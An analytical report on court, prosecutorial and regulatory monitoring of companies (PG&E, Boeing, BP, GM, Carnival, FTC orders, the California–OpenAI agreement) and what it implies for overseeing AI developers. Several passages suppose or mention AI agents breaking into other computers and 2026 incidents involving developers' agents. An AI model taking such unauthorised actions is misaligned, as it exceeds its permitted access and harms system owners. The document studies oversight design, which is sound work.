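Alsup assessed the probation six days before it ended on January 25, 2022, in *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E’s Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). By his count, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, which burned nearly 1.5 million acres and 23,956 structures and killed 113 people. He concluded that the court had failed to rehabilitate the company, which remained "a continuing menace to California".

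The figure of 113 deaths may be slightly too high. KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* reports 111. The monitor's list of victims also shows 111 deaths during the probation period. The total is 113 only if it includes two people who died in a 2015 fire. The difference does not affect Alsup's conclusion.

He blamed two habits. PG&E had outsourced its tree work for decades, and he believed it did so partly to have someone else to blame in court. He regretted not requiring the company to hire more than 30 inspectors. PG&E also preferred to keep the power on unless it knew of an actual or imminent fire. On the day of the Dixie Fire, PG&E knew that two of the three customers on a remote line had lost power, and the third was a railroad with backup batteries. It could have turned off the line without inconveniencing anyone, but left it on for hours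 while staff looked for the fault.

Two months earlier, in its *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021), PG&E had accepted responsibility for the fires and admitted that it had more to do, but maintained that its system had become fundamentally safer. The monitor thought that PG&E's practices were becoming safer and that the shutoffs had almost certainly saved lives, but he considered the company's results on wildfires inadequate.

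Five years of probation probably could not have solved the whole problem. PG&E had neglected its trees for decades, and Alsup estimated that it needed at least seven more years to come close to catching up. The company also planned to bury 10,000 miles of power lines, a project the monitor expected to take 15 to 20 years. Drought and dead trees made the fires worse, although Alsup pointed out that these were reasons for PG&E to work harder.

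A court also could not easily change state policy. PG&E largely met the numerical targets in its state-approved wildfire plans but still caused deadly fires. Some of those targets fell from year to year. The monitor urged the state to consider new rules. After probation ended, the state awarded PG&E a safety certificate because the company had met the statutory requirements, as Dalton describes.

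Victims and others asked Alsup to extend the probation. He thought the closest precedent limited it to five years, though later rulings had weakened part of its reasoning. Federal prosecutors did not ask for more time, and he decided not to extend it on his own. Alsup suggested splitting PG&E into at least two companies, but did not claim any power to order this.

### The state's safety monitor

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates PG&E, ordered the company to hire an independent safety monitor for five years and rejected its request for a shorter period, according to RTO Insider's *independent safety monitor (ISM)*. Filsinger Energy Partners, a consulting firm, signed the contract on January 27, 2022, two days after PG&E's probation ended.

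This monitor covers both gas and electricity from the start, and chooses what to examine in consultation with the commission. According to the CPUC, it reports to the commission and the public every six months. It cannot rely on a judge to add conditions, but it works for a regulator that approves PG&E's spending and can keep supervising the company after a court would have to stop. Cal Advocates, the state's advocate for utility customers, cited one of its reports when it asked the commission to make PG&E file a plan for catching up on replacing overhead wires.

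The eighth report, Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026), describes a much safer company than the one Alsup released. PG&E's equipment started 879 fires in 2025, down from 1,382 in 2021, and none of the 2025 fires burned more than 100 acres. Over the previous three years, fires from its equipment had not killed or injured anyone or destroyed any structures.

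Much of the improvement seems to come from settings that cut power to a line within moments of a disturbance. Filsinger puts the reduction in ignitions from this "fast trip" approach at 65 percent, although it also causes more outages for customers. PG&E introduced the settings in July 2021, while still on probation, in response to the Dixie Fire rather than a court order. Alsup called them a clear step forward and wondered why PG&E had not adopted them earlier.

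Probation may therefore have achieved more than Judge Alsup believed when it ended. He and the monitor had spent years pressing PG&E to put safety ahead of keeping the power on. But the fires, the lawsuits and the state's new rules pushed in the same direction, and we can't know what PG&E would have done without a monitor. Three years without a death is also a short record, because wildfires depend heavily on the weather.

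PG&E still has a backlog of old repairs. In its latest review, Filsinger checked 400 poles and other structures awaiting repairs, deliberately including many of the oldest cases. It referred 19 of them to PG&E, which decided that five needed faster repairs. Those five had been waiting since 2019–2021. In February 2026, PG&E also had about 167,000 recorded obstacles to its tree work, such as missing environmental permits, and roughly a quarter were more than 360 days old.

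PG&E has at least one other monitor, under a court judgment over the Dixie Fire. According to that monitor's first *Annual Compliance Report*, which covers the period to April 2023, the job includes checking samples of PG&E's inspections and its commitments to the counties that burned. Filsinger Energy Partners (2025) reported to the legislature that it also has a separate agreement to observe PG&E's operations for the governor's emergency services office. This probably makes the firm better informed, but it also means the state relies on one consultant for two sets of findings.

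### Probation for an AI developer

If prosecutors managed to convict an AI developer of a crime, a judge could do several things that prosecutors using a DPA could not.

The court's most valuable power would be to change the monitor's assignment. Suppose a court convicts a developer over a break-in by its AI agents and tells the monitor to review how it isolates them during tests. A year later, the more serious danger might be a released model that helps people make weapons. At PG&E, the monitor's assignment did not cover the fires until more than 100 people had died. A better order would let the monitor tell the judge about any serious danger from the first day, even one unrelated to the original crime.

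The order would also need deadlines for repairs. Automated tests can produce thousands of examples of a model misbehaving, and the developer may not know how to fix the cause. A rule modeled on Alsup's 90-day limit for worn hardware could require the developer to stop using the model for the affected tasks if it could not correct a dangerous fault within a fixed time. Without such a rule, the developer might keep postponing difficult repairs, as PG&E did with its crossarm, while the monitor found more faults every quarter.

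A judge might be more willing to stop an AI developer than an electric utility. Delaying an unreleased model could cost the developer a great deal of money, but no customer would lose a service they already have, whereas a power shutoff can disable medical equipment. Once hospitals and businesses depend on the model, withdrawing it could do serious harm, and the developer could object much as PG&E did to the shutoffs. A judge who wanted to stop a model would therefore have to do so before its release.

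## Safety monitors at Boeing, BP, General Motors and Carnival

PG&E's monitor inspected trees and power poles as well as the company's procedures. Most monitors examine process, meaning how a company makes decisions, keeps records and reports problems. Fewer examine the product, meaning the aircraft, ship or other thing that can hurt people. A product monitor might check that the bolts holding a door are in place, while a process monitor would check that mechanics record every door they remove. Prosecutors and judges have had to choose between the two in several physical safety cases, of which Boeing's is the best documented.

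### What Boeing did

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. The Max had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose pitch up in one extreme test maneuver. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose back down. At first the software could activate only at high speed, but Boeing later extended it to nearly the whole speed range, including the speeds used around takeoff and landing.

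Boeing disclosed the change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that judged airworthiness, but not to the separate group that decided how much extra training pilots needed. The training group had provisionally approved a course that a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. Simulator training would have cost airlines far more and made the Max harder to sell. In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the Max noticed the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The two men then deliberately hid the change from the training group, as Boeing admits in the statement of facts attached to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

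Prosecutors therefore charged Boeing with defrauding the officials who set pilot training, not with designing a dangerous plane. Because a monitor's assignment depends on the violation, this choice influenced every later proposal for a monitor.

### Three years without a monitor

In January 2021, prosecutors filed the charge and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement on the same day. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. Prosecutors did not require a monitor, saying that the misconduct was not pervasive, involved few employees and had no help from senior management. Columbia law professor John Coffee called this finding unprecedented in a Corporate Crime Reporter interview, *Columbia Law Professor John Coffee Says Boeing Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. He argued that prosecutors could not know it was true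 because they had not investigated the company themselves or relied on an independent law firm.

The finding also did not cover whether Boeing had tested its compliance program, which was the most important question at Stericycle. Boeing had appointed its first global chief compliance officer in May 2020, less than eight months before it signed the agreement. At a hearing in January 2023, prosecutors and Boeing both opposed the families' request for a monitor.

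On January 5, 2024, two days before the DPA's term was due to end, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) came off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. In May, prosecutors declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to extend its anti-fraud program to its factories, not because of the blowout itself. They found three main weaknesses in the factories.

The first was work done out of order. Boeing's own risk assessments had found that this could lead it to deliver an unairworthy plane, but senior executives prioritized keeping planes moving through the factory. Boeing's compliance staff took no part in those assessments. Workers also sometimes removed parts without creating the required record. Finally, Boeing received hundreds of reports about the stamps that mechanics and inspectors use to confirm finished work. In April 2024, it disclosed that employees at its South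 Carolina plant had stamped unfinished steps as complete.

These findings show that fraud and safety are hard to separate. Boeing relies on the factory's records when it certifies to the FAA that each new Max is airworthy, so a false stamp can both leave a plane with a defect and make the certification false. But the findings are the prosecutors', and no court has tested them. Boeing agreed to attach them to its later settlement only on the understanding that they were the government's views.

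### The monitor the judge rejected

In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, and serve three years of probation with a monitor. Under the text of the deal, in the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), the monitor would have assessed Boeing's anti-fraud program and how well it connected with the safety and quality programs. The monitor could not have reviewed the substance of any design, engineering or manufacturing decision, or judged whether Boeing had correctly followed FAA rules. This role was narrower than the one Richer describes in *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*, in which the monitor would have overseen Boeing's safety and quality procedures.

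The minimum qualifications matched this assignment, requiring expertise in fraud law and experience with compliance programs at a listed company. They did not require any knowledge of building aircraft, although prosecutors could have asked for more in the public job posting.

The deal's stated reason for the limit was to avoid displacing the FAA. Boeing (2024) also argued that a monitor must not usurp the FAA's role, since the agency was already overseeing the company closely. The concern is reasonable because a monitor and a regulator could give a manufacturer conflicting instructions about the same part, and the FAA has the engineers and the legal authority to ground a plane. But Boeing's crime was to deceive the FAA, which can only act on what it knows, so the limit works only if the monitor can make the company honest with the agency.

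Suppose a mechanic removes a panel to reach something behind it and never creates a removal record. That record would normally keep Boeing from certifying the plane until someone had reinstalled and reinspected the panel. Without it, nothing alerts the person who certifies the plane. A monitor who samples removal records might find them all complete, while someone who looks behind the panel would see the missing bolts. A good process monitor could catch some of these omissions by watching mechanics work and comparing what they did with what they recorded, which the plea deal probably allowed.

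Many of the victims' families opposed the deal, though their objections to the monitor were more about who would control it than about engineering. They argued that prosecutors had supervised Boeing for three years and failed, so the court should choose the monitor and receive its reports. They also wanted ignoring the monitor's recommendations to count as a probation violation, whereas the deal made only hiring the monitor a condition of probation. Prosecutors replied that they had long experience with monitorships and that their plan would spare the probation office the work. At a hearing in October 2024, prosecutor Sean Tonolli defended the whole settlement as reflecting the best facts the government could prove at trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Tells Judge Boeing Plea Is The Best The Govt Could Do* (2024).

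Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024), he gave two reasons, both about the monitor. Prosecutors had promised to select the monitor in keeping with the Department's "commitment to diversity and inclusion", and he did not believe their assurance that race would play no part. He also thought the deal wrongly sidelined the court. He reasoned that if Boeing had breached the DPA, the government's attempt to ensure compliance had failed, and the public interest required the court to step in.

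Neither reason concerned the ban on reviewing engineering. Even if prosecutors had removed the diversity clause and given O'Connor control of the fraud monitor, the monitor still could not have reviewed engineering.

### From monitor to consultant

The rejection left the families with weaker oversight of Boeing. On May 29, 2025, the company signed a non-prosecution agreement that required no guilty plea and replaced the monitor with a consultant. Boeing's lawyers included Mark Filip, who had been PG&E's monitor.

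| | Monitor in the 2024 plea deal | Consultant in the 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Prosecutors choose from six candidates, after Boeing strikes one if it wishes | Boeing proposes one candidate for prosecutors to approve |
| Term | Three years | Two years |
| Minimum number of reports | Three | Two |
| What the public sees | A summary of each annual report | Normally nothing |
| Recommendations | Boeing must adopt them unless it objects | Boeing decides, but must explain any refusal to prosecutors |
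| Review of engineering decisions | Excluded | Excluded |

The consultant has some independence. The consultant can go to prosecutors at any time, must report any apparent crime directly to them, and meets with them and Boeing at least every three months. But the job is partly to help Boeing, and the consultant mostly observes the company's tests of its own program.

Boeing also agreed to pay the families another $444.5 million, or about $1.3 million for each person killed. It still had to spend $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, although it could count money it had spent since July 2024.

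Prosecutors justified the change by citing improvements in Boeing's program and closer FAA oversight since the blowout. This fits the policy Galeotti had issued 17 days earlier, which treats another regulator's supervision as a reason against imposing a monitor. Prosecutors also argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape any further punishment. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the agreement and dozens more did not oppose it, Yamat reports in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*.

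Other families wanted a trial. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, accused prosecutors of hiding their intention to sign a binding agreement before the judge had ruled on dropping the charge. Under the NPA, prosecutors had to keep their promise not to prosecute even if O'Connor refused to dismiss the case. Cassell claims in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the Department had never done this before in the rule's history of more than 70 years.

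O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, though he disagreed with prosecutors' decision to drop it. He noted that they had once considered a guilty plea and a monitor justified, but now expected Boeing to fix its culture by "retaining a consultant of its own choosing", as quoted by The Texas Lawbook. He agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". But he concluded that he could not block a dismissal merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest. He had been able to reject the earlier deal because it included a guilty plea.

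A federal appeals court rejected the families' challenges in March 2026. It ruled that Boeing's breach had made their complaint about the 2021 DPA moot, and that prosecutors had consulted them adequately about the new agreement. It also held that the victims' rights law did not let it review the merits of the dismissal. The court declined to rehear the case in May, and its decision took effect on June 18, according to the Justice Department's timeline of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

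The consultant must submit a first report within a year of being hired. Passengers are unlikely to learn what it says, because all of the consultant's work will stay confidential unless prosecutors and Boeing agree to release it, prosecutors decide that disclosure would help them do their job, or the law requires it.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, some of them connected with the Alaska Airlines blowout, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The alleged violations included interfering with the independence of safety officials. If the FAA is right, Boeing had been undermining the kind of oversight that prosecutors relied on when they dropped the monitor.

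### Wells, cars and ships

BP accepted two monitors when it pleaded guilty over the Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which a drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing workers and causing an enormous oil spill. One monitor covered ethics, and the other covered process safety, the engineering discipline of preventing explosions, fires and leaks. The process safety monitor reviewed how BP managed drilling risks, and so dealt much more directly with the hazard than Boeing's monitor would have.

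The roles were probably separate because BP had admitted both to negligence that led to deaths and to misleading Congress about how fast the oil was leaking. An engineer who understands well pressure may not know how to investigate a misleading letter to Congress, and a lawyer who can do that may not understand well pressure. But some failures fall under both roles. If a manager skips a pressure test because a bonus depends on finishing the well on time, each monitor might leave the matter to the other. Boeing had a similar gap within the company, since its compliance staff took no part in assessing safety risks.

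At General Motors, a faulty ignition switch could slip out of position while a car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. People died in crashes where the airbags did not inflate. GM's offense was concealing the defect from its regulator and the public. Its deferred prosecution agreement limited the monitor to reviewing the company's processes for recalls and safety reporting, so the monitor did not judge whether GM's cars were safe. This scope suited the violation quite well, because some GM employees had known about the switch and the company had failed to act. But a better recall process can't help with a defect that nobody at the company has recognized. Prosecutors dropped the charge after the agreement ended, which showed that they were satisfied with GM's compliance but didn't mean they had checked its cars.

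Carnival's case involved the most direct inspection. A subsidiary had illegally dumped oily waste at sea and falsified records to hide it. The court put the company on probation with a court-appointed monitor and a separate technical auditor. The auditor inspected ships, including their pipes and tanks, while the monitor reviewed the company's environmental compliance as a whole and examined why problems kept recurring.

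Carnival committed further violations despite the outside audits. Employees discharged plastic mixed with food waste and falsified more records. The company also sent teams to ships before the auditor arrived, to find and fix problems that the audit would otherwise have recorded. The judge summoned senior executives to answer for the violations in court. Carnival's conduct suggests that inspections are of limited use when the company knows the date in advance. But the outside scrutiny gave the court a reason to act, whereas at Boeing the public learned of a serious failure when part of a plane came off.

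### Product or process

The table compares what each arrangement covered.

| Company | Product or process? | What the choice could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2021 | Neither, since it had no monitor | Weak factory controls and false records |
| Boeing, 2024 and 2025 | Process: the anti-fraud program | Bad engineering that the company reports honestly |
| BP | Mostly process, but close to the hazard, with ethics separate | Failures that involve both engineering and ethics |
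| General Motors | Process: recalls and safety reporting | Defects that nobody at the company has noticed |
| Carnival | Both: ships and the compliance program | How ships operate when nobody expects an inspection |

Process monitoring is useful because one monitor can't inspect every aircraft, and a company that handles warnings properly will find many faults that an outsider would miss. Process monitoring also fits the law better, since prosecutors can more easily prove that a company lied than that it designed something badly. But it only works if someone else can judge the product. Boeing had the FAA, and GM had a car safety regulator that could order recalls.

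AI developers have no equivalent of the FAA, which must certify a new airliner before airlines can fly it. If prosecutors copied the Boeing limit into a settlement with a developer, the monitor could check whether staff had completed the required safety tests and reported the results truthfully, but not whether the tests were any good or the model was safe to release. The developer would be left to make those judgments, which a regulator makes in aviation.

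## Federal Trade Commission orders: algorithm deletion and AI governance programs

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already order AI developers to change how they build and run their systems, although it does not certify AI models. It polices business practices across most of the economy, and it has an advantage over prosecutors because it doesn't have to prove a crime or, in most cases, intent. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in the fall of 2026 that hacking laws do not extend easily to AI agents, partly because the main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally.

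### Unfairness, deception and money

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* applies this unfairness test to an AI company.

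Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework to test every model for hacking ability before release, then releases one without testing it. If customers cared about the promise, the FTC could call it deceptive even if the model never hurt anyone. Unfairness would be harder to prove than deception because the FTC would have to persuade a court that the injury was "likely", and a model with only a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster might still be far too dangerous to release. However, a developer can protect itself from deception claims by promising less.

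Most cases end in a consent order. FTC staff investigate, the commissioners vote on a complaint and a proposed order, and the public can comment before a final vote. For Rytr, a small AI company, the last two steps took 82 days. The orders commonly last 20 years, four times as long as a typical corporate integrity agreement. If the FTC sues in federal court instead, a judge has to approve any settlement.

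The FTC has less power to obtain money from companies. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC's main authority to sue in federal court does not let it make companies repay their gains. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It has more options when a company breaks a specific rule, such as the one against impersonating businesses and government agencies. Since that rule took effect in 2024, the FTC has completed 14 enforcement actions, with more than $80 million in consumer redress, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026). The FTC has no comparable rule on AI safety.

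Once a company is under an order, each violation can bring a civil penalty. Legal 500's *FTC Staff Send Warning Letters To 25 Healthcare Plan Marketers* (2026) lists the current maximum as $53,088. The total depends heavily on how the FTC counts violations. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue broke one duty every day for a year, it would owe at most $19.4 million, or about 0.1 percent of its revenue. If it misled a million users and each counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $53 billion. A court would be unlikely to impose that much, but the possibility gives the FTC a strong position in negotiations over a second offense. In a first case against a company, the FTC's main tools are the duties it can write into the order.

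### Algorithm deletion

One of those duties is algorithm deletion, which requires a company to destroy models or algorithms built from data it obtained or used unlawfully. If the company had to delete only the data, it could keep the model it had trained on them and most of the benefit of breaking the law.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | It collected Facebook users' data through an app that falsely promised not to identify them | The data and any algorithms or equations that came from them |
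| Everalbum (2021) | It misled users of its photo app about facial recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and facial recognition models trained on users' photos |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its Kurbo weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
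| Ring (2023) | It let staff view customers' private home videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Videos it had unlawfully reviewed, and models and algorithms derived from them |
| Rite Aid (2023) | It used inaccurate facial recognition on shoppers | The images, and any algorithms developed from them |

The FTC has mostly left verification to the companies. Rite Aid had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in writing and tell any third parties that had received the data to delete it too, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC's Rite Aid settlement*. A false confirmation could expose a company to penalties, but the FTC would probably need a whistleblower or a new investigation to find a hidden copy. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt and did not contest the case, so the FTC had little to check and hardly anyone to punish.

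Algorithm deletion suits a small model trained for one purpose on one company's data, but it would be much harder to apply to a large general-purpose model. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion words and obtained 1 billion of them, or 0.01 percent, unlawfully. An order covering anything derived even partly from those words would require the developer to destroy the whole model. The developer would have to repeat the training without those words to replace the model lawfully.

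A court might prefer a narrower remedy, in which the developer keeps the model but removes the influence of the unlawful data, a process called machine unlearning. Training spreads the effect of each text across a vast number of the model's internal settings, so nobody can simply find and delete the affected part. A developer can train a model to stop repeating the unlawful material, but an outside reviewer would struggle to prove that the model no longer contained the information.

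The developer may also have used the model's output to train a newer one, and the order would have to specify whether the newer model must also be deleted. If the model had been published for download, the developer could not recall the copies. The more hospitals and businesses relied on a model, the less willing the FTC would be to order its deletion, much as the health department's inspector general has avoided excluding large drug manufacturers.

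A more basic problem for AI safety is that the FTC usually orders algorithm deletion because a company obtained its training data unlawfully. An AI agent can break into another company's computers even if its developer obtained all of its training data lawfully. The Rite Aid case is the nearest precedent, because the FTC objected to how the company used its system as well as to where it got the images.

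### Rite Aid and facial recognition

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them, called the police, and in some cases accused them of stealing in front of friends or family. The system sometimes matched a customer with someone whose alleged offense had happened thousands of miles away.

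The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or asked its suppliers whether they had. It also alleged that the company used blurry images, did not track how often matches were wrong, and did not train employees adequately. According to the FTC, false matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighborhoods than in mainly white ones.

Testing before use matters because a system with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100,000 people visit a chain's stores each day and the system wrongly flags one in 1,000, or about 100 innocent customers. If it also catches all ten real shoplifters who come in that day, only about one alert in 11 is correct. A manager would not learn this from a reported accuracy of 99.9 percent without also considering how many shoppers were innocent.

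The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. After that, it would need a program to identify and control the risks before using such a system again, and would have to stop if it could not control them. It also had to notify customers whom it enrolled in a database or acted against, and answer their complaints in writing. The order covered systems in which a person helps with the analysis, so Rite Aid could not avoid the order by having an employee approve each match.

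Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify compliance every year. The company also needed outside assessments of its data security, but not of its facial recognition's accuracy. If the FTC copied this arrangement for an AI developer, an outside firm would check whether the developer kept customers' data safe, while the developer tested its own models.

Rite Aid disputed the facial recognition allegations, saying that it had run a pilot program in a limited number of stores and stopped before the FTC began investigating, as Alder reported in The HIPAA Journal. The FTC also accused it of violating a 2010 data security order that required it to make sure its contractors protected personal data. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had carried out many of its checks on contractors orally, without keeping records. The second case came 13 years after the first order. A 20-year order gives the FTC a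 long time to catch violations, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks for them.

A federal judge entered the new order on February 26, 2024, while Rite Aid was in bankruptcy. The order is a useful model for an AI governance program, but its most interesting part was never really tested because Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, more than three years before the ban would have ended.

### Facebook's assessors

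Facebook provides much better evidence about outside assessments, because it had them both before and after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A 2012 consent order required Facebook to run a privacy program and have an independent assessor review it every two years. Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and Facebook learned of this in December 2015. Its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, still concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017.

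The lawyer Megan Gray argued in a 2018 critique that the public mistook these reviews for audits. The orders asked for an "assessment", which is looser than an audit and let the assessor rely heavily on what managers said about their own controls. On this view, PwC could reach the wrong conclusion even if it was careful, because it could confirm that Facebook had a procedure for supervising apps without testing whether an app had taken data it should not have. The distinction between process and product at Boeing applies here too.

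In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a record $5 billion for violating the 2012 order and accepted a new 20-year order. Its board had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, nominated by a separate committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the company's compliance officers, whom he could not dismiss on his own, each had to certify compliance every quarter and every year.

The new order also demanded more of the assessor, which had to base its conclusions mainly on its own sampling, testing and interviews rather than on managers' assertions. It had to brief the privacy committee every quarter, and the FTC could approve or remove the assessor. Around the same time, the FTC made similar changes to its data security orders in general. Assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions and could not withhold their documents from the FTC by claiming privilege.

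Those changes followed a 2018 decision in which a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security program without specifying what the company had to do. An order requiring an AI developer to keep its models "reasonably safe" would be open to the same challenge, so the FTC would do better to require particular tests, logs and approvals.

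Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who dissented from the 2019 settlement, objected that it did not change the business model that gave Facebook a reason to collect so much data. He was right that a privacy committee does not remove that incentive, but the stronger assessment rules do seem to have helped. In 2023, the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program at Facebook, by then renamed Meta, even though the company was paying the assessor's fees. This time, the FTC acted on the findings.

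The FTC proposed barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied with the order. Meta challenged the proceeding in court. A similar condition on an AI developer would be closer to the FAA's power over new airliners than anything in the Boeing settlements is, because the developer would need an outsider's approval before release. But the assessor would approve the program, not the model, so the order would have to make testing each model part of the program.

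### What the FTC has done about AI since 2024

FTC orders can also end early, as Rytr's did. In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of providing a tool that could write fake customer reviews. The case was one of five in a campaign called Operation AI Comply, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, as Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* notes. Rytr agreed to stop offering the tool, and the order became final that December.

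The FTC set the order aside 371 days later. In a July 2025 plan, the White House had told it to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported that only two of the FTC's five seats were occupied, both by Republicans. One was the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original case and had argued that its theory would also condemn anyone who made pencils or printers. The two commissioners concluded that the tool had legitimate uses, and that the complaint had not alleged that anyone had published a false review or that Rytr knew of one.

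He had a point about the evidence, because the complaint relied on what customers might have done with the reviews. But the episode shows that a 20-year order may depend on who runs the FTC next. The law lets the commissioners cancel an order whenever they decide the public interest requires it, and a company that wants to be free of its order has no reason to object.

The FTC has continued to bring cases over false claims about AI. The Rytr decision cited with approval an order against DoNotPay over claims about its AI service. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over their "Active Listening" AI marketing service. These cases fit Ferguson's view that the FTC should punish companies for what they tell customers rather than for what a tool might do.

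The incidents of 2026 have drawn the FTC into AI safety more directly. On September 30, it confirmed an investigation of AI companies that it had opened in the summer. According to Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, the investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and METR, an independent research group that tests AI models. Both companies had used METR to analyze incidents involving their agents. The FTC has limited power over nonprofits like METR, so it may mainly want the group's evidence.

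Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, since it could compare what the companies told customers about safety with their own records.

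On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other, unnamed AI companies. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). By November 4, the FTC had taken no formal action against the companies and had not given a date for the testimony (Infobae, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*, 2026).

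Ferguson has rejected the idea that the agents acted independently. He told Reuters in September that the logs showed the systems following instructions, and that nobody would blame a tool for doing what someone had told it to do. He had defended Rytr, but that case was different because Rytr made a tool that its customers might have misused, while the developers in the 2026 incidents were running their own agents.

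The distinction would limit what an FTC order could cover. The FTC could plausibly require a developer to isolate its agents during tests and keep complete logs. It could also hold the developer to its public promises, which Zweifel-Keegan thinks include the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in September. But if criminals used a released model to attack a hospital, the developer could cite the Rytr decision in its defense. Under that decision's reasoning, the FTC would have to show at least that the developer knew, or had reason to know, what the criminals would do with the model.

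## State settlements and lawsuits over safety at AI and platform companies

State attorneys general can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, much as the FTC can, and they also supervise charities. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so when it wanted to restructure in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop it. Both agreed not to object in return for commitments, including some on safety. Neither had to allege that OpenAI had broken the law.

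### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company that the nonprofit controls. A 2025 plan turned the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which has a public mission as well as shareholders. On October 27, 2025, OpenAI and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, agreed on conditions for this change in a memorandum of understanding.

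The strongest terms in the text from the California Attorney General (2025) concern the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The nonprofit and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and send the Attorney General a copy.

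When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair cannot be one of those directors but can attend all their meetings and see any safety information they receive.

These powers go well beyond those of the consultant at Boeing, who can only make recommendations. But the committee is not a monitor, because its members are directors of OpenAI's own nonprofit, the state does not choose them, and they do not have to report their findings to the state. The nonprofit also controls the company only as long as it keeps a special class of shares, which its board can give up.

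Bonta receives information in other ways, most of which concern the company's structure.

| What OpenAI must provide | When |
|---|---|
| Notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority | In advance |
| Notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission, a cut in the nonprofit's rights, or a headquarters move out of California | At least 21 days before |
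| Meetings with senior people from the company | Every quarter, or more often if needed |
| Meetings with members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee | Twice a year |
| A public report on progress toward the mission | At least once a year |

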